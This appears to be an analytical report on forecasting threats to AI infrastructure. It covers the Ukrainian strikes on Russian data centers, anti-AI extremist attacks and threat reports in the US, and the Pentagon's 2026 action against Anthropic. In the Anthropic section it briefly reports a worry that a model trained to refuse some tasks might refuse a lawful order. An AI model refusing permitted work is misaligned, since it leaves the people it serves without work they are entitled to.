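Vanguardia's *Ataques de Ucrania a los centros de datos rusos interrumpen los servicios* gives the dates of Ukraine's five strikes. The data centers' owners confirmed each attack but released few details.

| Date | Place | Owner | Supercomputers on site | What the owner acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | two | fire and complete shutdown |
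| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | none of Yandex's three | several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | one | complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | one planned for 2027 | an attack, with services normal |
| October 18 | near St. Petersburg | VK | none reported | an attack, with services normal |

Yandex lost the use of all or part of three of its five data centers in four days. This disrupted its taxi, delivery and cloud services, as well as banks and shops that rented its servers. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had less at risk at Balakovo because its data center there was still under construction.

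The effect of the last strike is less clear. VK, which runs the social network VKontakte, said its services were available as usual. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, claimed serious damage. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) reports that VK's network connectivity fell to 56% of normal. But the attack also damaged a nearby electrical substation, so the drop is weak evidence about the condition of the servers.

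Russia continued its campaign, and its defense ministry claimed a drone strike on a data center in Dnipro on December 2, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). Ukraine's campaign seems to have paused after October 18, though minor strikes may have gone unnoticed. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), The Moscow Times' November 11 survey of the damage, described only the October attacks.

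### How much Russian AI lost

The damage to ordinary computing was large. The Moscow Times puts the affected sites at roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity. That figure comes from an October 12 article, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. Full repairs could take up to six months. On November 10 Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and had permanently lost the rest. Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* estimates the lost capacity at about 115 megawatts, in a market that was already 150 to 200 megawatts short. AI projects now have to compete with other customers for the remaining capacity.

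For more than two weeks, it was unclear whether the strikes had damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. The Russian outlet T-invariant reported that the strikes might have disabled all three, but Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* noted that nobody had confirmed this. On October 26, Yandex said that none of them was damaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

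Yandex's statement is not conclusive, because the company has customers and shareholders to reassure. The company also gave no date for switching the machines back on. T-invariant's report and Yandex's statement could both be true, because an undamaged supercomputer cannot train a model while it has no power or is being moved. If Yandex is right, its AI work lost some months of computing time because of the strikes, but the chips survived.

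Losing the chips would have been much worse, because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 processors, a 2020 model that Western sanctions make hard to replace. Herman Gref, who runs Sberbank, said on September 29 that his bank and Yandex were struggling to buy modern graphics processors. The internet specialist Mikhail Klimarev explains in *Atacuri cu drone în Rusia* (Teodoreanu, 2026) that a Russian buyer must first find a seller who is not afraid of the sanctions, then pay high prices through intermediaries.

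On October 16, Connor Martin argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the strikes would probably set Russian AI back further because these chips were so hard to replace. He expected almost no effect on the global AI race. Yandex's statement ten days later, if accurate, removed much of the reason to expect that setback to Russian AI.

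There is no good evidence so far that the strikes delayed Russian AI by years. Vanguardia reports that most experts expected repairs to take months if not years, and quotes Klimarev as saying that the attacks left Russia far behind in the AI race. But Russia was already behind. Sberbank put the gap with American and Chinese developers at six to nine months, and Martin cites a Kremlin-aligned university that put it at three to five years. Neither figure measures the effect of the strikes. A delay of years would be more plausible if Yandex turned out to have lost its chips after all, or if the Balakovo supercomputer were delayed well past 2027.

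Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, claimed that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media. Researchers the BBC consulted found no evidence of this, and one group that tracks pro-Russian bots saw no change in traffic. According to Infobae, Zelensky's office then explained that he had meant the general mood on social media, not a measurable fall in bot activity.

### Retaliation in kind as an indicator

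An analyst in late September had good reason to expect Ukraine to attack Russian data centers. Both sides had already struck each other's energy sites, ports and online retailers' warehouses that year. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough method for estimating a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. Three out of three therefore becomes four out of five, or an 80% chance that a fourth kind of target would also come under attack from both sides. This is probably too high, because it is easy to forget the kinds of target that only one side attacked. Even 40% would have been far higher than an estimate based on the history of Russian data centers, since Reuters described Sasovo as the first major strike on one during the war.

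The rule does not specify how soon a reply will come, and Ukraine's first drone reached Sasovo three weeks after the attack on De Novo. An analyst who expected a reply within days could easily have abandoned the forecast by the end of September, much as Grabo's colleagues abandoned theirs in the Laos case.

Zelensky's announcement came too late to warn of the first strike. On October 8, after drones had hit Sasovo, he said: "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." He added that Ukraine was responding to attacks on its data centers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Four more strikes followed within ten days. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* quotes a social media post by Fire Point from October 14, after the Balakovo attack and four days before the strike on VK: "You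 didn’t think it would stop with just Yandex, did you?"

These statements were stronger evidence of a coming attack than Rezaei's threats against the Gulf data centers, which depended on a war that might not resume. Zelensky was talking about Russian attacks that had already taken place, and Ukraine was already sending hundreds of drones into Russia on some nights. However, the statements did not identify the next target. No one seems to have counted how often Ukrainian leaders promise a mirror-like response that never comes, so any likelihood ratio for these statements is a guess.

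Russia continued to claim attacks on Ukrainian data centers, but Ukraine apparently did not retaliate in kind for the later ones. It may have run out of Russian data centers that its drones could easily reach, Russian air defenses may have improved, or Ukrainian commanders may have decided that oil depots were more valuable targets.

### Why a yearly rate misleads

By October 18, Ukraine had carried out five major strikes on Russian data centers in about 4.6 years of full-scale war, or roughly 1.1 a year. If strikes happened independently at that constant rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years would be 1 − e^(−1.1*t*), or about 3% for any ten days. This would be true whether the ten days began in a quiet week in 2023 or on the morning after the Sasovo attack, because one strike would not change the chance of another.

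The October strikes were clustered instead. The gaps between them were one, two, three and four days, and no other strike was reported for weeks afterward. The yearly average overstated the strike rate for most of the war and greatly understated it for eleven days in October, when Russian operators most needed a good estimate.

One remedy is to assume that each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks, as seismologists do when forecasting aftershocks. In an invented example, the background rate is one attack a year, and each attack leads on average to 0.8 more, half of them within five days, half of the remainder in the next five, and so on. Just after an attack, the expected number over the next ten days is 0.03 from the background rate plus 0.6 from the latest attack, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.63), or about 47%. After 30 days without another attack, the chance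 for the following ten days drops to about 4%.

In this model, each strike makes the next more likely. But Ukraine may have decided once to attack a list of data centers and needed eleven days to work through it. In that case the five strikes reflect a single decision, and the danger ends once the last target on the list has been hit. An analyst cannot tell from the dates alone which explanation is right. Under either one, the strikes are not independent, so they provide far less evidence than five separate attacks would, and analysts should pay more attention to what might start another series.

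Clustering data centers also undermines backup plans, because separate buildings do not face independent risks in a war. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data center but was unprepared to lose three, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. The network of sites planned in the Emirates has the same problem.

### Attacks on AI or on the economy

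Ukraine hit the Balakovo site, which was supposed to hold Russia's largest supercomputer, and both sites where Yandex kept its supercomputers. Some coverage presented the campaign as an attack on Russian AI, including the headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026), on the Balakovo strike. But the presence of supercomputers is weak evidence of that motive, because an attacker choosing the largest data centers within reach would have hit much of the same AI hardware.

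The attackers seem to have chosen Kaluga more for its size than for any AI computing there. On October 9 Yandex's third supercomputer was still running at Vladimir, yet the drones went to Kaluga, which held none of the company's three supercomputers, though it may have held other servers for AI. Fire Point described Kaluga as Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point*.

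Ukraine's military said it struck the VK data center because the company supported Kremlin propaganda, the Russian army and the arms industry, according to *Ukrainian USF pilots struck VKontakte data centre near St Petersburg*. Drones also set fire to an oil terminal, an oil depot and a warehouse of the online retailer Ozon that night, Cybernews reports in *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg*. The first strike was at Sasovo, where the data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the arms industry. The Kyiv Independent could not establish which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit, as it reports in *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The attacks on Kaluga and Vladimir make it less likely that the Sasovo data center was hit by accident.

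Most of this evidence suggests that Ukraine was attacking the Russian economy and retaliating for Russia's attacks on Ukraine's economy. But AI development often shares buildings, and sometimes machines, with the rest of the economy. In September a Yandex executive described an automatic system that switches some servers from answering users' requests to training models when load falls each evening, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Bombing those servers to stop the daytime service would also stop the nighttime training, even if the attacker didn't know about it.

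The motive still matters for the base rate, because different questions call for different counts.

| Question | Attacks to count | How many of the five qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Will a state use force to stop AI development? | those with that purpose | none clearly |
| Will an attack shut down a site with AI supercomputers? | those that did so, for any reason | two |
| Will a country at war lose the use of data centers? | all strikes on working data centers | four |

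The last two counts exclude Balakovo because it was unfinished, and the third should include the VK site only if the damage was real. The warning signs also depend on the type of attack. War and strikes on the other side's data centers would be signs of a coming attack on the economy, while the rival's progress matters more for a preventive attack. Russia was too far behind the leaders in AI to give anyone much reason for a preventive attack.

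The motive for a strike matters a great deal to an American laboratory in peacetime, though the owner of a data center in a war zone can largely ignore it because the damage is the same either way. The October strikes mostly show what happens to large computing sites once two countries are already bombing each other, so counting them as attacks on AI developers would make American laboratories look like frequent targets.

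## Attacks by domestic extremists on AI companies and data centers

Data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine came under attack because their countries were at war. In the United States, police have faced threats from private citizens, posted online or left in notes at construction sites. In late May 2026, WIRED reported on leaked documents that show how police and intelligence agencies assess these threats. The documents run to more than 1,000 pages, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. They come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence.

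### The leaked threat reports

In a five-year forecast, the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" in which large protests turn into unrest and "anti-tech" extremist violence, especially in big cities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, a second-hand account, says the bureau pointed to followers of Ziz LaSota as a possible inspiration for others. LaSota is a radical on the fringe of the rationalist movement, an online community much concerned with the dangers of AI, so the example gives little support to a forecast about mass protest.

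A fusion center in Western Pennsylvania wrote that state-sponsored groups, criminals, homegrown extremists and environmental extremists "may target" American data centers, a list that covers nearly everyone who could want to attack one. The center also suggested that they might use the sites to mine cryptocurrency, which is a different problem from an attack. The published passages from New York and Pennsylvania include no probabilities.

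The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 bulletin from Philadelphia's fusion center, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which assessed that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested" in targeting AI data centers. "Likely" describes the extremists' interest, not the chance of an attack, and the center admitted that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the Philadelphia area.

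The center relied mostly on online posts. One user wanted to "burn down" data centers. An anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and illustrated the post with a cartoon of an old computer full of arrows. Users of an image board discussed magnets, explosives and an electromagnetic pulse weapon. The most specific example was a Facebook meme about a moral duty to sabotage data centers. Commenters on the meme named a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a potential target. The Intercept found the same meme elsewhere with no target named.

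### Confirmed attacks and plots

The Philadelphia analysts had few past attacks to draw on. By September 2025, the risk intelligence company RANE (2025) had found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure, though it expected AI to provoke more violence in the coming years.

Several more serious cases followed. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the European ones. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines the American record. Exame reports the findings in *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

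| Date | Place | Target | Known damage | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Equinix AI campus under construction | arson, extent unclear | anarchist cell claimed it |
| January 2026 | Berlin | power cables | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | anarchist network claimed it |
| April 6, 2026 | Indianapolis | home of a city councilor | 13 shots at the door | no arrest by late October |
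| April 10, 2026 | San Francisco | home of OpenAI's chief executive, then its offices | burned gate, vandalized glass doors | one man charged |
| June 14, 2026 (foiled) | Washington | UFC martial arts event at the White House | none | five people charged |

Someone fired at the house of Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had publicly supported a $500 million data center in his district, and a city commission had approved its rezoning five days earlier.

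Authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, attacked the doors with a chair and told guards he meant to burn the building and kill the people inside. He was carrying a document that called for the murder of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. A judge set a date for his preliminary hearing on July 8, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

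The Washington plot had much less to do with AI. Prosecutors charged five people with conspiracy to commit murder, and the authorities say the group planned to set off explosive-laden drones over the crowd and shoot people as they fled (Miami Herald, 2026). The Justice Department said opposition to AI data centers was one of the group's motives (The National, 2026).

McCabe's study classifies the two April attacks as terrorism because the attackers apparently meant to kill people and intimidate the wider public for political ends. Neither attack killed anyone, and the study found no link between them.

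The table therefore contains four attacks and one foiled plot, none of which directly struck a working data center. The true number of attacks is probably higher. Lubrano notes that nobody keeps a comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism, and GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, says most attacks on AI targets are minor and go unnoticed. The count depends even more on how an attack is defined. By early September, vandals had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's license plate cameras, which use AI, and including them would multiply the count by about 50. Many of those vandals may have cared about surveillance rather than AI in general.

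The two American attacks came four days apart, so only one of the seven quarters from January 2025 to September 2026 contained an attack that fits McCabe's definition. Laplace's rule then gives a two-in-nine, or 22%, chance of at least one such attack in a given quarter. The risk to any particular person is far smaller. If an attacker were equally likely to choose any of 500 executives and officials, an invented number, each would face a risk of about 0.04% a quarter. Altman's risk is presumably much higher, and an unknown engineer's much lower.

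### Many threats and few attacks

Threats are far more common than attacks. Police in dozens of American communities responded more than 100 times in about a year to threats related to data centers, according to a CNN investigation summarized in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. About 70 cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned assaults. There were also more than ten bomb threats at construction sites. CNN found that the threats almost never led to violence, and the Indianapolis shooting was a rare exception.

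On April 22, workers fled an Amazon construction site in Manassas, Virginia, after someone found a note about pipe bombs, which turned out not to exist. Thousands of workers left a site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, after a similar note in April and again after another a month later. The Chinese-language World Journal reports that police have found no suspects in the bomb threats in Utah, Virginia, Iowa or Maryland.

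Some threats are hard to interpret even when the police know who made them. In February, while Troy, Illinois, was debating a data center, a 33-year-old businessman suggested on Facebook that people "just start shooting" those involved. Police arrested him that day, and he faces criminal charges. He says people took his words out of context.

Threats can coerce people even if no one carries them out. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, reports that the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, cited death threats when she announced her resignation in May. A company was building a contested data center in the township at the time. An analyst who counts only shootings and fires would miss such cases.

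Data center opponents announce their hostility in public, but nearly all of them lack either the means or the will to do serious damage. With a hostile state, analysts usually face the opposite problem, since they often know roughly what weapons it has but struggle to work out whether it means to use them. An extremist attack also requires no military buildup that analysts could watch, because a person needs only a bottle and some gasoline to set fire to a gate. That leaves analysts with angry statements, which are weak evidence of a coming attack because they are so easy to make.

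After the Indianapolis shooting, one person said in reply to a Heatmap reporter's post that they would vote to acquit the gunman if they were on the jury. The comment shows that some people approve of the shooting, but it is weak evidence that its author would shoot anyone.

### Why most alarms are false

Opposition to data centers is too common to help identify an attacker. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll cited in ITPro's *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'*, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community and 11% supported one. Even if every future attacker is an opponent, knowing that someone is an opponent makes them only about 1.5 times as likely to be an attacker (100% divided by 65%). If the average person has a one in 20 million chance of carrying out an attack, an opponent has a chance of about one in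 13 million.

Flagging people for angry posts would still identify mostly harmless people, even though such posts are rarer than opposition and so should be more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people post angrily about data centers in a year and ten of them will attack something. A police program flags 90% of the future attackers and only 1% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate for a judgment based on social media. It flags nine attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so a flagged person has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the program could wrongly flag only about one in 110,000 harmless people, instead of one in 100.

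A second check can help if it looks for preparations, such as buying fuel or visiting an executive's street at night. If six of the nine flagged attackers and one in 1,000 of the harmless people show such signs, the police are left with six attackers and ten others, few enough to investigate properly. But they have missed four of the original ten attackers, and they could have found the preparations only by looking closely at thousands of people who had done nothing.

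A threat reported to the police is a much better indicator of violence than opposition is, though it is usually a false alarm. Even if one of CNN's roughly 70 cases had led to the Indianapolis shooting, which nobody has shown, the rate would be only 1.4%. That would justify a patrol car outside a councilor's house for a few weeks, but it is far too low to assume that the person who wrote the threat will carry it out. The figure may understate the danger, because a police visit could have stopped someone who was serious.

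The known cases suggest more than one way to detect suspects. According to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama had earlier called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. A search for violent posts could have found him, but also many people who never carried out an attack. The investigation of the Washington plot began on June 10, when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called the police. This is only one case, but a parent may notice preparations that a stranger reading posts cannot see.

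### Protest as a warning sign

The Philadelphia bulletin listed signs that the threat might be growing, including small acts of vandalism, more "disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts and extensive criticism of higher utility bills. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that the center was presenting legitimate political concerns as a breeding ground for something sinister. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund similarly criticized the reports that WIRED obtained. He said agencies have long treated protest and strong opinions as precursors to violence, and that suspicious activity reports often describe vague or innocent behavior.

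The arithmetic supports much of this criticism. People complain about electricity prices whether or not anyone is planning an attack, so these complaints have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Vandalism is probably a more useful sign. Arrests are also a poor measure, since some have little to do with violence. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes police arresting residents at public meetings, and Tom's Hardware mentions someone arrested for speaking a few seconds over the time limit.

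A spokesman for the Philadelphia police said such assessments help officials understand emerging threats and do not treat lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. The agencies also have a practical reason to look widely. Colorado officials warned in April that anti-technology ideas appealed to anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists alike. Lubrano thinks some attackers, including those in Indianapolis and San Francisco, have no ties to a particular movement, so police who watched only known extremist groups would probably miss them.

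In the invented example, the police have to look at about 1,100 flagged people to find one attacker. Spending a minute on each person's public posts may well be worthwhile to prevent a murder. Opening a file on each person or sending an officer to the door is a much greater burden, and will lead some people to stop going to meetings. Much of the disagreement between the agencies and their critics is about how much a false alarm harms the person flagged.

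That harm could grow if agencies and companies share more information, because a mistaken report could then reach an employer or a company's security department as well as the police. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about American citizens.

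Treating protesters as suspects might also make violence more likely. McCabe points out that members of the African National Congress turned to sabotage in 1961, after South African police violently suppressed the protest at Sharpeville and the government banned the organization. The Cold War movement against nuclear weapons and power, by contrast, stayed mostly peaceful. These two cases cannot show what American opponents of data centers will do, and The Soufan Center notes that many AI-skeptic groups have publicly rejected violence.

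The study recommends watching for coordination between attackers, copying of earlier methods, open support for violence in extremist communities, and a spreading belief that protests and elections cannot stop AI. It had found no organization directing attacks and no sign of independent attackers inspiring one another. The belief that politics is useless will be the hardest of these signs to use, because many people who lose a zoning dispute will express it without turning to violence.

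## The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

In February 2026, the US government threatened Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and gave it three days to comply. Unlike most people who threaten data centers, the government had ample means to do serious harm. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. This counts as coercive action because the Pentagon used threats and legal measures to make Anthropic change its terms, though it was not trying to stop the company from developing AI.

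### From negotiation to ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27.

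In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. That month he also said in a speech at SpaceX that the department's AI "will not be woke", as Angelo reports in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (2026).

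Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported both threats the same day.

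Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4.

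### The reasons each side gave

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans (which he noted was illegal) and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By the Pentagon's account, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses a product it has bought.

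Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the formal case for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a calmer case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

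Anthropic said it was describing the limits of its product and was not second-guessing military decisions. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its February 27 statement, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

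Michael's main technical worry, that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot do this, and the government did not contest that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. A more ordinary worry, that a model trained to refuse some tasks may end up refusing a lawful order, is harder to dismiss.

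### What the laws allow

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. It lets a president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the steps the Pentagon was considering unprecedented.

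The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the legality of a DPA order would depend on what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein, 2026). An order for the version of Claude that the Pentagon already had, without the two contract clauses, would look fairly similar to an ordinary priority order. An order to train a new Claude that never refuses would be more doubtful, since federal regulations let a company reject orders for things it does not supply. The regulations also let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, so Anthropic could have contested even the milder order. Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat, so the courts never had to decide the question.

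A supply chain risk designation shuts a supplier out, which is the reverse of what a DPA order does. According to CTV News, Anthropic was the first American company to receive one publicly. Hegseth relied on two laws at once. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary favorable to the Pentagon, explains that the second is broader.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
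|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or subvert a national security system | deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | unlawful, August 27 | lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Position in late November | struck down | in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

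### How the courts divided

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, about four weeks after Trump's post, and ruled in August that they were illegal. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include a supplier openly insisting on its terms. The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

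The DPA threat also hurt the government in court. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. Michael further weakened the government's case by telling Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal. Threats that help in a negotiation can later be used as evidence that the official reason for carrying them out was a pretext.

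The D.C. Circuit ruled more favorably to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Section 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as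 supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts applied different laws, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But it rejected a retaliation claim much like the one she had accepted, so the courts disagree on substance. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

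After Hegseth's announcement in February, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's post, and Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Much of the early damage therefore came from Hegseth's broader order, which the government later admitted had no legal basis.

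Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to establish a base rate, and a forecaster would also need to know how many similar requests the court denied in those years. Appeals courts deny most such requests.

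### Forecasting the government's choice

On the evening of February 24, an analyst knew who was threatening whom, with what measures, and the deadline. It was still unclear whether the two sides would make a deal, which measure Hegseth would choose if they did not, and whether it would survive in court.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst put the chance of no deal by Friday at 70%. If there was no deal, the chances might have been 60% for a designation, 10% for a DPA order, 20% for a canceled contract and nothing more, and 10% for a deadline that passed quietly. The overall chance was then 42% for a designation and 7% for a DPA order. On February 26, the analyst would have learned more from Amodei's refusal than from anything the Pentagon said. The refusal might have raised the chance of no deal to 95%, which lifts the two estimates to 57% and 9.5%.

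There were good reasons to think a designation was more likely than a DPA order. The Pentagon could issue a designation with its own paperwork, while a DPA order would have left it depending on the work of a company it was fighting. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had also warned that using the DPA this way would destroy the bipartisan support that keeps the law strong (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). One reason to doubt a designation was that Claude was reportedly the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, which made it hard to give up (The Decoder, *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*). Hegseth, however, told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from.

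Using two laws improved the government's odds of keeping at least one designation in force. If each designation had an even chance of surviving in court and the rulings were independent, at least one would survive 75% of the time. If the two courts were certain to agree, the figure would be 50%. The real chance was somewhere between, since the judges were considering the same events under different laws. The Pentagon could still exclude Claude even though a court found the government's conduct illegal, an outcome that an analyst would have missed by asking only whether a court would rule that way.

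### What a deadline adds to a threat

Unlike Iran's threats against data centers in the Gulf, a deadline gives analysts a date. It also makes a threat somewhat more credible, because an official who lets a public deadline pass looks weak. But officials sometimes extend deadlines, and an analyst would need to know how often before assigning this indicator a likelihood ratio.

The deadline was useful in February, but Trump acted 73 minutes before it. Anyone at Anthropic who had planned to make a final offer in the last hour would have been too late.

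The negotiations were a poor indicator of Anthropic's safety. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft contract language from December until March 4, and Lin concluded that the talks and the punishment had proceeded independently. An analyst who had seen only their polite, sometimes hopeful emails would probably have greatly underestimated the chance of a designation. American analysts made a similar mistake before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

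### The chance of a seizure

Seizing an AI laboratory would give the government control of it, perhaps temporarily, while nationalizing it would make the government its owner. Nothing in this dispute went that far. The designation pushed Anthropic away from the government, and a DPA order would have left the company with its existing owners.

The leading precedent on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had taken over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses to fill military orders, but Congress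 wrote it for factories, and it is unclear whether it would cover an AI laboratory.

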